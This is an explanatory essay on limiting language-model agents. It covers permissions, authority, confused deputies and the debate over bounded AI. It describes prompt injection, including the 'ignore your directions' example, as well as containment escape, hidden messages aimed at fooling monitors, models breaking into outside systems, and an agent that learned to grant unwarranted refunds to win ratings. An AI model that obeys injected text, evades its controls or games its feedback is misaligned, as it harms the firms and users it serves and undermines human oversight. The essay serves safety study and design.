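# Limits on the learning, tool use and authority of language model agents

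## Agents, tools, permissions and authority

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, proposes an action, reads the result and proposes the next action. The action may be searching a mailbox, running a command on a computer, changing a database or making a payment. An agent's mistake, such as sending the wrong email, can take effect before anyone reviews it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does little until a person acts on it.

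The supply of tools for agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. Limiting what programs can do is a much older problem. Computer scientists were working on it by the mid-1960s, when many people had begun to share one machine. Most of the vocabulary below comes from computer security, the field that grew out of that work.

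### One turn of the loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. A tool call is the model's request that the harness perform a named operation with given arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs on the user's computer.

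In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a list containing tool definitions, standing instructions, a description of the limits on shell commands, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A server turns the list into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes, and the model continues the sequence.

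The continuation is either a reply to the user or a tool call. Here the model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the longer list back to the model, so the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model replies without making another call. If the list grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces it with a summary.

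The model changes nothing outside the conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the process this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." A check in the harness can therefore stop a bad action regardless of why the model proposed it. But the README is now in the same input as the user's request, so its author has supplied part of what the model reads.

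Describing a limit to the model is separate from enforcing it. Codex CLI does both for its own shell tool. The model's input describes the sandbox, and the sandbox restricts which files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers. Those tools typically connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents, and must enforce their own limits.

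### Four places where an agent can change

An agent that only runs this loop starts each new conversation as it started the last. Many agents do not, because they carry something over from one task to the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, represent such a self-evolving agent by four components, θ = (M, mem, T, W), and any of them can change:

- The model's weights, M, are the numbers that training sets. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results.
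- Memory, mem, holds material from earlier tasks. The coding agent SE-Agent distils strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new ones.
- Tools, T, grow when an agent writes a small program during one task and keeps it for others, or fetches somebody else's program from a public site.
- Workflow, W, is the order of steps and the division of work, often among several agents. A system called AFlow searches through possible workflows, written as code, using feedback from running them.

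*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four headings. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) broadens the second to include system prompts and user profiles. The broader heading makes sense because an agent that rewrites its own standing instructions has changed even if its notes and weights have not.

Shao and colleagues write the change as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). The trajectory, τ, is the sequence of situations and actions in the task just finished, and r is feedback, either from outside or from the agent's assessment of its own work. If the agent reads a README, a web page or an email, τ will include that text, whoever wrote it. The formula doesn't record who supplied any part of τ or r, so a designer who wants that record, known as provenance, has to add it.

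### Ability, permission and authority

An agent's abilities, its permissions and the effects it can cause are different things, though people often confuse them. Ability depends on both the model and the harness. Zhu and Cai cite coding agents that performed better with a redesigned set of commands, on the same kind of model. Permissions are separate from ability, and they observe that a strong model may have none while a weak one has broad credentials. Training can improve a model without giving it access to the payroll, for example, and removing that access doesn't reduce the model's skill.

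*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on secure programming, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, while authority includes all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a system's password file. Bob does not, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes any text Bob requests into the file, then Bob has authority to write to it, although no list of permissions shows this and nobody has broken a rule.

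An agent's authority can go far beyond its permissions. For example, an agent might have a single permission, to save files in a shared folder called "reports". Every night, a scheduled job runs any scripts in that folder under an administrator's account. The agent can therefore delete user accounts or copy the payroll by saving a script that does so and waiting for the job to run. Removing the scheduled job would take away nearly all of this authority without changing the agent's permission.

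*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends a request to another agent that has that permission. The receiving agent treats the request as an authorized instruction and carries it out.

How far a set of permissions reaches is hard to calculate, and Miller compares several ways of trying. Listing current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because the list omits indirect routes. Working out exactly which effects Bob will ever be able to cause is intractable, because the answer depends on the future behaviour of every program between him and the file. Miller therefore turns to overestimates. The cruder one looks only at who can reach whom and assumes that every program on the way will pass along whatever it can. The finer one also uses what is known about the behaviour of some trusted programs. With EA for the exact set of effects,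 BA for the behaviour-based estimate and TA for the crude one:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Both estimates are safe, because any effect outside TA or BA is also outside EA. TA is easy to compute but rules out many harmless arrangements, and Miller prefers BA. Ten years later, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, 2016) proposed formal definitions of these bounds.

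The preference for BA is hard to apply to agents because it requires an intermediary program whose behaviour a person can vouch for. A language model that reads strangers' text is a poor candidate for that role, and a harness with fixed rules is a much better one.

An agent can also have authority without being authorised, because an effect is authorised only if someone entitled to allow it has done so. The agent with the "reports" folder, for example, has authority over the payroll even though no one authorised that.

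### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard rule for granting permissions, which is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

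Two of their companion principles matter as much for agents. The first is that a system should refuse access by default and specify the conditions for allowing it. A mistake in those conditions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets things through unnoticed. The second is that the system should check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply this to agents by deciding whether to allow each tool call individually, so that a broad credential issued at the start does not authorize every later action.

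Miller found it unclear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and thought the difference was enormous. For example, the agent with the "reports" folder has about as little permission as an agent can have, but it can still take over the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of this weakness. They concentrated on direct access but conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to treat indirect access separately.

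Most computers make even least permission difficult. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. (In the paper, "authority" means access to a resource, which is closer to "permission" as defined above, but the phrase is now common.) The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open for the right person. For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under.

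An agent that a user starts from a terminal, with no sandbox, inherits all of the user's permissions. It can delete any file the user can delete if it has the file's name, even if nobody has decided that the task requires that permission. As Miller and colleagues point out, systems of this kind also assign rights coarsely, to accounts rather than to each running program. An agent that sorts holiday photographs therefore gets the same access as one that prepares the tax return.

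### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is dangerous to a program that serves more than one party. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

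Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want a file there, and the directory had not been named when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject only the billing file, but that would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler held permissions from both the company and the user, and its request to open a file did not indicate which of them it was using.

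Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable grants that both identify a file and permit its use. With capabilities, a user could pass on only access he already had.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The definition requires neither malice nor a bug in the usual sense.

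A language model can be in the same position as the deputy. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named a weakness that Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text from English to French. The text told the model to ignore its directions and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!", and the model answered with exactly that. The result was only a silly reply because GPT-3 could only return text.

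Suppose instead that a bookkeeping agent reads a firm's inbox and can send mail from the firm's account. A stranger emails an ordinary invoice with a line beneath it asking for the last three months of bank statements. The agent can open the firm's files and use its account, but the stranger can't. If the agent forwards the statements because of that line, all four conditions hold. Surapani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the two roles of a tool such as an inbox. The agent needs permission to use it, and it also supplies text that nobody has vetted.

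Writers on agents use the term "confused deputy" for two situations that need different remedies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for an agent that gives an employee everyone's salary on request because the agent has access to the personnel database, even though the employee doesn't. Running the query with the employee's own permissions prevents this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for an agent that injected content steers towards an attacker's goal. If that content makes a bookkeeper's agent email bank statements, running the agent with the bookkeeper's permissions doesn't help, because the bookkeeper is allowed to email them.

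Agents can also mistake data for instructions. Hardy's compiler never mistook a file name for an order, and its programmers could point to the line that wrote statistics and the line that wrote debugging output. A model, by contrast, produces a tool call from its whole input at once. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that detecting injections, training models to favour real instructions and marking some text as data all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The agency also warns that there may never be a complete remedy, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

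The Record, a security news site, wrote in its report on the same post that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That is a fair description of the model, but too strong a claim about the system around it. A harness with no tool for sending email will not send any, even if an email has misled the model.

### The three limits

Designers can restrict an agent of this kind in three places:

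- A limit on sources of learning determines which experiences, and which feedback on them, may change the agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow.
- A limit on tools determines which tools the agent may call, with which arguments and on which resources.
- A limit on messages determines which messages count as instructions, as permission for an action or as feedback on past conduct. The agent may use anything else it reads as information, but has no duty to obey it.

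A single email can test an agent's limits on authority, tool use and learning. For example, a supplier might tell a bookkeeping agent to send future payments to a new account, add that the finance director has already agreed, and praise last month's transfer as excellent work. The email appears to contain an instruction, a permission and feedback, but the supplier is not entitled to give the agent any of these. If the model acts on the email anyway, a limit on tools can still block a payment to an account the firm has not approved. A limit on learning can keep the new account number out of the agent's notes, where next month it would look like long-established information.

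## The case for limiting an agent

A limit on an agent usually costs something. A bookkeeping agent that can't send email is safer than one that can, but then somebody else has to send the payment reminders. The general argument for paying that price predates language model agents. Much of it comes from a debate that took shape in 2012 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a then hypothetical system that could do nearly any kind of mental work. The argument has five premises:

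1. Nobody can yet verify that a general agent's aims are good.
2. To do serious harm, an agent needs certain abilities, permissions or information.
3. Designers can withhold these and still keep most of the agent's value.
4. The limits will hold against the agent they limit.
5. People will choose limited agents over unlimited ones.

A society has to consider the last premise because a few powerful unlimited agents could undo the benefit of many limited ones, but a firm with one agent can ignore it because the firm only has to make its own choice.

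### Aims that nobody can verify

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, but nobody can reliably tell from the trained model what its aims are. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considers it unwise to assume that future systems will be more transparent. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite models that covertly pursued misaligned goals, deceived people and subverted safeguards, and see no guarantee that larger models will do this less.

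Specifying good aims in advance is hard too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), repeats a reader's example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient decides to die sooner. This meets the stated goal, since the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

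Drexler questions whether useful systems need broad aims. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops, so there is little to gain from treating it as an agent with plans for the world. This argument is reasonable for translation, but it applies less well to an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls to achieve a result.

There is also a case for limiting an agent with excellent aims. A stranger's email can trick such an agent into misusing its permissions, which makes it a "confused deputy", and the firm is protected if the agent lacks the permission the attack needs.

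### What to withhold

The main proposals differ in what they remove from an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed removing the ability to act. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he said plans routes better than he can but doesn't seek to maximise any quantity. *Tools versus agents* gives his definitions, in which a tool and an agent both use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. In a present-day agent, this is roughly the difference between a harness that displays the model's proposed tool calls and one that runs them.

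Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI may act only on goals of limited scope. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a system that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. Such a system carries out short-term goals that users give it and does no open-ended planning of its own. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* adds that a system with limited tasks may need only limited resources and powers of thought. Its designers can then avoid running a dangerous search, rather than run it and try to ensure that the answer is safe.

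A bounded goal isn't enough to limit an agent, because processes inside the agent may still be unbounded. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of a broomstick with a bounded chore. If one part of the broomstick tried to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible", that part would have no natural stopping point.

Drexler would limit AI systems by withholding information and resources. In his model, people get the benefits of general intelligence from many AI services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded time and computing power. Developing new services is itself one of these services. Learning is separate from use, so a development process can learn from millions of miles of driving while the system in each car stays fixed between upgrades. Designers can also control what each service receives, how large its model is and what it retains after a task. As an example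 of how missing information limits a system, Drexler points out that none could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, focuses on an AI's abilities. Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability. Some combinations of abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe, and some are enough to deliver much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence. Between these two thresholds there may be a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are useful and still safe. Mateusz conjectures that this zone exists, and lists its size, shape and stability as open questions.

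The proposal describes each system by the limits on its effects and by how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. For a bookkeeping agent, the four entries might look like this:

| | Bound on effects | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (the firm's accounts) | It can pay only approved suppliers, up to a daily total | The bank holds each payment for a day, and a bookkeeper can cancel it |
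| Outside the domain | It has no outgoing email and no other network access | An attempted connection raises an alarm, and staff can shut the agent down |

A system counts as bounded if these entries are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants the bounds to be tighter outside the domain, where designers usually have less control. The less certain designers are about a bound, the more they need a reliable way to interrupt the system.

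*The Family of “Least X” Principles* spreads the idea over many more dimensions. It starts from least privilege and applies the same rule to intelligence, context, memory, autonomy, scope, communication, computing power and several other things. Its two worked examples show why a single setting from "weak" to "strong" would be too crude:

| Limit | Component that writes code | Component that checks code for security |
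|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | High | Medium |
| Privilege | Low: reads specifications, cannot deploy code | High: reads live configurations |
| Context (knowledge of the wider system) | Low | High |
| Persistence (memory between runs) | None | Low |
| Autonomy | Low: a person reviews its code | High: rejects insecure code by itself |
| Scope | Writing code only | Security only |

The more capable component has fewer permissions and no memory, while the component with access to live systems has narrower skills. The same list includes a rule that designers should use the least general method that works. It ranks methods by how hard they are to verify, from fixed rules, the easiest, to systems that learn from feedback or modify themselves, the hardest. A self-evolving agent would be among the hardest to verify. The list contains design rules but no experiments measuring how much each rule improves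 safety.

### Harm through advice

Karnofsky's tool has no permission to act, but it can have considerable authority in the sense of the previous section, because people act on what it tells them. Withholding permission protects them only to the extent that they can judge its advice. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky imagines a system that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user asks why, but nobody can check the answer. Requiring plans to be understandable gives the system a new target, which it could meet by changing what the user believes.

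In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, looks more like an agent with a hidden goal when the whole system is considered. Drivers follow its directions, their driving changes the traffic, and the company measures the results and adjusts the product. Gwern also expects people to check a system less as they trust it more. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks for the most effective plan that uses all available resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

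Drexler's answer is to ask for several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, from a system that has not been optimised to get its advice accepted. He concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. So withholding tools removes an agent's direct routes to harm, but it can still cause harm through a person who cannot or does not check its advice.

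### Separating useful abilities from dangerous ones

Yudkowsky doubts in *Limited AGI* that designers could easily remove an AGI's dangerous abilities and leave the rest. He argues that its skill in thinking about cars and planes would come from something more general than a handmade module for each, so designers would have no separate control for each subject.

The examples in the Bounded AI proposal show how hard it can be to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Its laboratory assistant should read papers, design experiments and correct faults as they arise, but have no good model of human psychology and no computer skills that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Such an assistant is at least imaginable. Its software engineer should write and test software but be unable to introduce backdoors (hidden ways into a program) deliberately. This is much harder to imagine, because an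 engineer who can recognise and close a backdoor knows most of what is needed to make one. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. He thinks such domains are common, and excludes the automation of AI safety research as a whole because people understand that domain too poorly to bound it.

Mateusz used the models of early 2025 as evidence that an AI can have one ability without another. OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed to add four-digit numbers, which the older GPT-4o did easily. Language models had so far made little economic difference, and he cited the view that they hadn't yet done anything important.

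Most of this is now out of date. By late 2026, general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The old failures, such as trouble with noughts and crosses, were also the wrong kind of evidence, because a designer needs a lasting weakness in a particular dangerous ability. The proposal would restrict computing skill in its laboratory assistant, desktop assistant and software engineer, but computing is among the things that models do best.

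One of his examples, AlphaFold, has held up better. It is valuable for predicting the shapes of proteins and has no general abilities that someone could misuse. Mateusz also suggests that a model for drug research could do without training data about politics or society. Drexler predicted that economics would favor such specialized systems, because abilities outside a system's task cost money. He argued that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a bus will never set a land speed record. General language models have gone against that forecast, because developers found it worthwhile to train one large model and use it for translation, planning and programming.

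How far this will go is disputed. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. If so, agents' abilities may remain uneven for a long time, but designers still couldn't choose where the weaknesses are.

Hyland and colleagues accept that useful and dangerous abilities may not separate cleanly, and that some work, such as open-ended science, needs generality. They propose dividing the work among several bounded agents and keeping apart the things that could cause harm in combination. One component may hold information without permission to act on it, and another may propose a step that a third must approve. The component that assigns the work could end up with all the information and tools, which would recreate the single powerful agent. They suggest narrow mandates and cross-checks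 for that component too, but warn that coordination can use more resources than specialisation saves.

For agents built on today's general models, permissions and information are much easier to withhold than abilities. A firm can't remove its bookkeeping agent's ability to write a persuasive email, but it can run the agent without a tool for sending one. How much less useful this makes an agent depends on its job. The bookkeeping agent probably loses little, while an agent whose whole job is to negotiate with strangers loses nearly all its usefulness.

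### Limits that hold against the agent

Relying on permissions brings a new problem. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the joint system of model and surrounding software. Software can extend what the model does by giving it tools, or narrow it by monitoring its reasoning. But he concedes that limits added after training work only if the model lacks the ability to get around them. Designers turn to such limits when they can't control the model's abilities, yet the limits still depend on the model lacking certain abilities.

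In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recommends assuming that every model will be able to escape and reproduce itself. A designer who accepts this can't rely on a model's current lack of skill as a safeguard. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect agents to push against their limits. More resources and cognitive power help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the pursuit of them throughout the system.

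The concession matters more for some limits than for others. A clever argument may persuade a second language model that reviews the agent's requests, but argument alone won't let the agent use a tool it doesn't have. Drexler similarly argues that a system, however intelligent, cannot perform a task that requires information it doesn't have. The principle is sound, but an agent that reads the web and an inbox constantly receives new information, much of it from people its designers don't know.

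Mateusz also describes a scheme that he suspects nobody meant entirely seriously. Developers would train a scientific AI on a corpus translated entirely into Sumerian and lock it in a secure environment. A weaker model would translate its output into English, but only when the subject was medical research. To manipulate a person, the AI would first have to trick the translator, and if it escaped, modern texts in Sumerian would be easy to spot. As with most layered defences, the realistic aim is to make escape harder and more visible, not impossible.

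Some of the "Least X" rules achieve less than is claimed for them. One would require deterministic outputs, so that the same input always gives the same output, to eliminate hidden messages in the choice of words. This removes messages carried by random variation, but a deterministic component can still use one phrasing when a document contains a password and another when it doesn't, and a second component could learn to interpret the difference. Another rule sets strict time limits because deception takes computation. These limits may hinder a slow model, but faster hardware weakens them by allowing more computation in the same time.

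Interruption works only if people notice the trouble before the damage becomes unacceptable and can still stop it, as Mateusz says. A one-day bank hold on a payment leaves time to cancel it, but nobody can take back a customer list that has already been sent outside the company. People also make mistakes when they set limits. In several incidents in 2026, a misconfiguration connected models under test to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems.

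The premise is therefore more plausible for a bookkeeping agent behind a small, simple harness than for the superintelligence of the original debate. Engineers can attack the bookkeeping agent's barrier themselves and repair any holes they find. But if a system were much more capable than its testers, their failure to find a hole would be weak evidence that none exists.

### Whether people will choose limited agents

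In his essay, Gwern argues that Tool AI is uncompetitive. The first half of his argument is economic. Under Amdahl's law, as parts of a process get faster, the steps nobody has improved come to take up most of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Human review may also stop adding quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

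The second half of the argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose its next training example, run an experiment or consult a database learns more efficiently than one given a fixed set of data. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, and doesn't account for the harm a mistaken action could do.

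Software that acts without asking was already normal in 2012, when Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Karnofsky that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without seeking approval. Developers of language models have since moved towards systems that also act without asking. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes this to business sense and demand from users. The large and growing supply of tools that let agents take actions is also evidence of this trend.

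Drexler replied that buyers want services, and that a general agent with open-ended goals adds nothing they would pay for. He granted that automatic decisions have an advantage in missile defence and trading, where speed matters. But strategy unfolds over years, he argued, so a system that could make excellent decisions can instead suggest equally good options to a person. Yet he conceded a good part of the premise, since he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents and expected people to build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevented it.

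A better reply to Gwern is that his economic argument is mostly about human approval, and many limits don't involve a person. A trading program can act in microseconds and still have a hard cap on the size of its orders. Checking a payment against a list of approved accounts delays a bookkeeping agent by a tiny fraction of a second. Bounded AI takes this approach by allowing a system to act within a domain. Much of the argument about intelligence also concerns actions such as choosing training data, which don't require permission to use anyone's bank account. That argument does count against strict limits on what an agent may learn from, because they remove some of the data the agent would have chosen.

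Developers therefore probably won't adopt burdensome limits without outside pressure, though they are likely to accept light ones. Mateusz says that the biggest laboratories are not interested in systems whose safety comes from being bounded, and suggests that governments could require a specification of limits for high-risk uses. Hyland and colleagues think that the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties for models on general-purpose ones, may already push some developers towards specialised systems. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the possibility that language models that plan well but don't act would give a boost to dangerous agents once somebody built such agents, which complicates the case for promoting tools as the safe option.

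### Limits, corrigibility and values

Limiting an agent is different from making it corrigible or value-aligned, though people often confuse the three. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for example by letting its principals change its instructions or shut it down. It is value-aligned if it aims for good outcomes. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wrongly concludes that a supplier has changed banks. If the agent is limited, the harness blocks payment to the new account. If it is corrigible, it may try to pay, but it will stop if the bookkeeper objects and won't try to get around the objection. If it is value-aligned, it aims to serve the firm well but could still make the payment because it has the facts wrong.

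The first commenter on the Bounded AI post asked whether the proposal wasn't just corrigibility under another name. The reply was that it concerns systems too weak to need full corrigibility. The commenter also doubted that people would stop at limited systems, because other developers would build stronger ones whatever the leading laboratories did. The reply was that the kinds of AI in wide use may change how people see the risks and benefits, though changing their views might not be easy. The commenter thought the purpose of a bounded or corrigible agent should be a "pivotal act", one large action that makes the world much safer from later AI, and this was broadly accepted in the reply.

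The commenter described two lines of work on corrigibility. One looks for a precise goal that would keep a system correctable even when it is very powerful. The other trains a system to behave correctably and keeps it weak enough that the training doesn't break down, so in this approach limits and corrigibility support each other. Ideally, such a system would reason very well in a narrow field and poorly about how to take over the world, but the commenter thought it hard, given current understanding, to make a system good at the first without also making it good at the second.

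Yudkowsky suggests that limitation may be part of the corrigibility problem. An agent that had to build a helper with imperfect aims would want to limit that helper, just as people want to limit the agent. The distinction between limits and corrigibility still matters to an engineer, who can read the list of accounts that a harness will pay but has to infer corrigibility and good values from the model's behaviour, because they are dispositions of the model.

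## How learning from experience changes an agent's conduct

An agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month after an engineer tests it, even if nobody has edited its code or retrained its model, so the test results may no longer describe it. Developers accept this because an agent that starts each task from nothing has to work everything out again. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an assistant that retains a user's corrections and an agent that turns successful runs into reusable procedures.

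Attackers can plant bad lessons in an agent that learns from experience, but the agent can also go wrong without an attack. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists both manipulation and ordinary adaptation as sources of safety-relevant errors.

### What the updates reward

Shao and colleagues model self-evolution, as described earlier, with a function f that updates the agent after each task from the trajectory τ and the feedback r. The designer looks for the f that gives the highest total utility over a series of tasks:

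max_f Σᵢ u(τᵢ, rᵢ)

The utility u usually measures how well the agent performed. The formula gives no weight to refusing a harmful request or asking before an irreversible step, so an update can erode those habits without lowering u. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that an agent that chooses which memories to keep based on task performance tends to drop those that record a safety constraint, which leaves later versions with no sign that the constraint existed.

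Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that departs from what its designers intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. The term covers both a model that no longer refuses to write malware and an agent that has saved a program with a security hole.

### Weights, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues found that self-training made every model they tested less safe. Some of these models came from Absolute-Zero, a method that trains a model on tasks it invents. When the researchers reran that training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, its safety declined gradually, although the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. SEAgent, a system that operates a computer as a person would, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training but not afterwards. Extra safety training helped only a little, raising one Absolute-Zero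 model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

To test tools that agents write themselves, the researchers built 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a user first asks the agent to unpack an archive, and the agent may save a small program to do this. The user then asks it to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path that overwrites part of the operating system. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the saved program was itself unsafe, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check when using it. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with agents that write a new program for the second task, so it can't separate the danger of reuse from that of careless programming.

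Agents can also adopt other people's programs. Researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused only 0.27%. When the instructions told the agent to assess the project's safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the time. It could evidently recognise much of the malicious code but had not checked for it without that instruction.

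AFlow started with a workflow of a single step that writes an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, the workflow made three independent attempts and then selected or combined them. The optimised workflow refused 5.6% of requests for malware, down from 36.3%, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In one case, the last step selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message, because the first program was more detailed.

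A rough calculation suggests that the system needn't have learned anything about malware. Suppose the model refuses in 36.3% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the last step always chooses an answer over a refusal. All three attempts would be refusals only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, but real attempts by one model are not independent, so it can't be the whole explanation. A safety instruction in the last step reduced attack success only to 77.5%.

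### A coding agent's memory

Memory is the easiest component to change, since changing it only requires adding text. Shao and colleagues had the coding agent SE-Agent distil strategies from 50 real software problems in three rounds, without changing the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They then asked the agent for malicious programs, such as viruses and ransomware, with and without the strategies in its memory.

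| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory and a caution | 66.9% | 13.1% |

With memory, a quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in working malware. The comparison is also flawed because the standing instruction differed. Without memory, it was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant, but with memory it also encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. Some of the change may come from that encouragement rather than from the strategies themselves.

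The last row shows another change of wording, a short caution that the agent's memories are for reference only and that it must decide independently. This recovered over a quarter of the lost refusals, which makes it more plausible that the original wording caused some of the loss.

### The refund example

In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent handled 100 requests in a row, keeping a record of its actions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten queries. Its conduct was stable at first. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted a refund that the customer had no good claim to and received a high rating. By round 60, its test results had collapsed. It had come to associate refunds with high ratings and began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked.

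The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The weights never changed in this case, although people usually discuss reward hacking as a fault of training. The firm wanted good service and measured it by ratings, and a free refund raises a rating whether or not the service was good.

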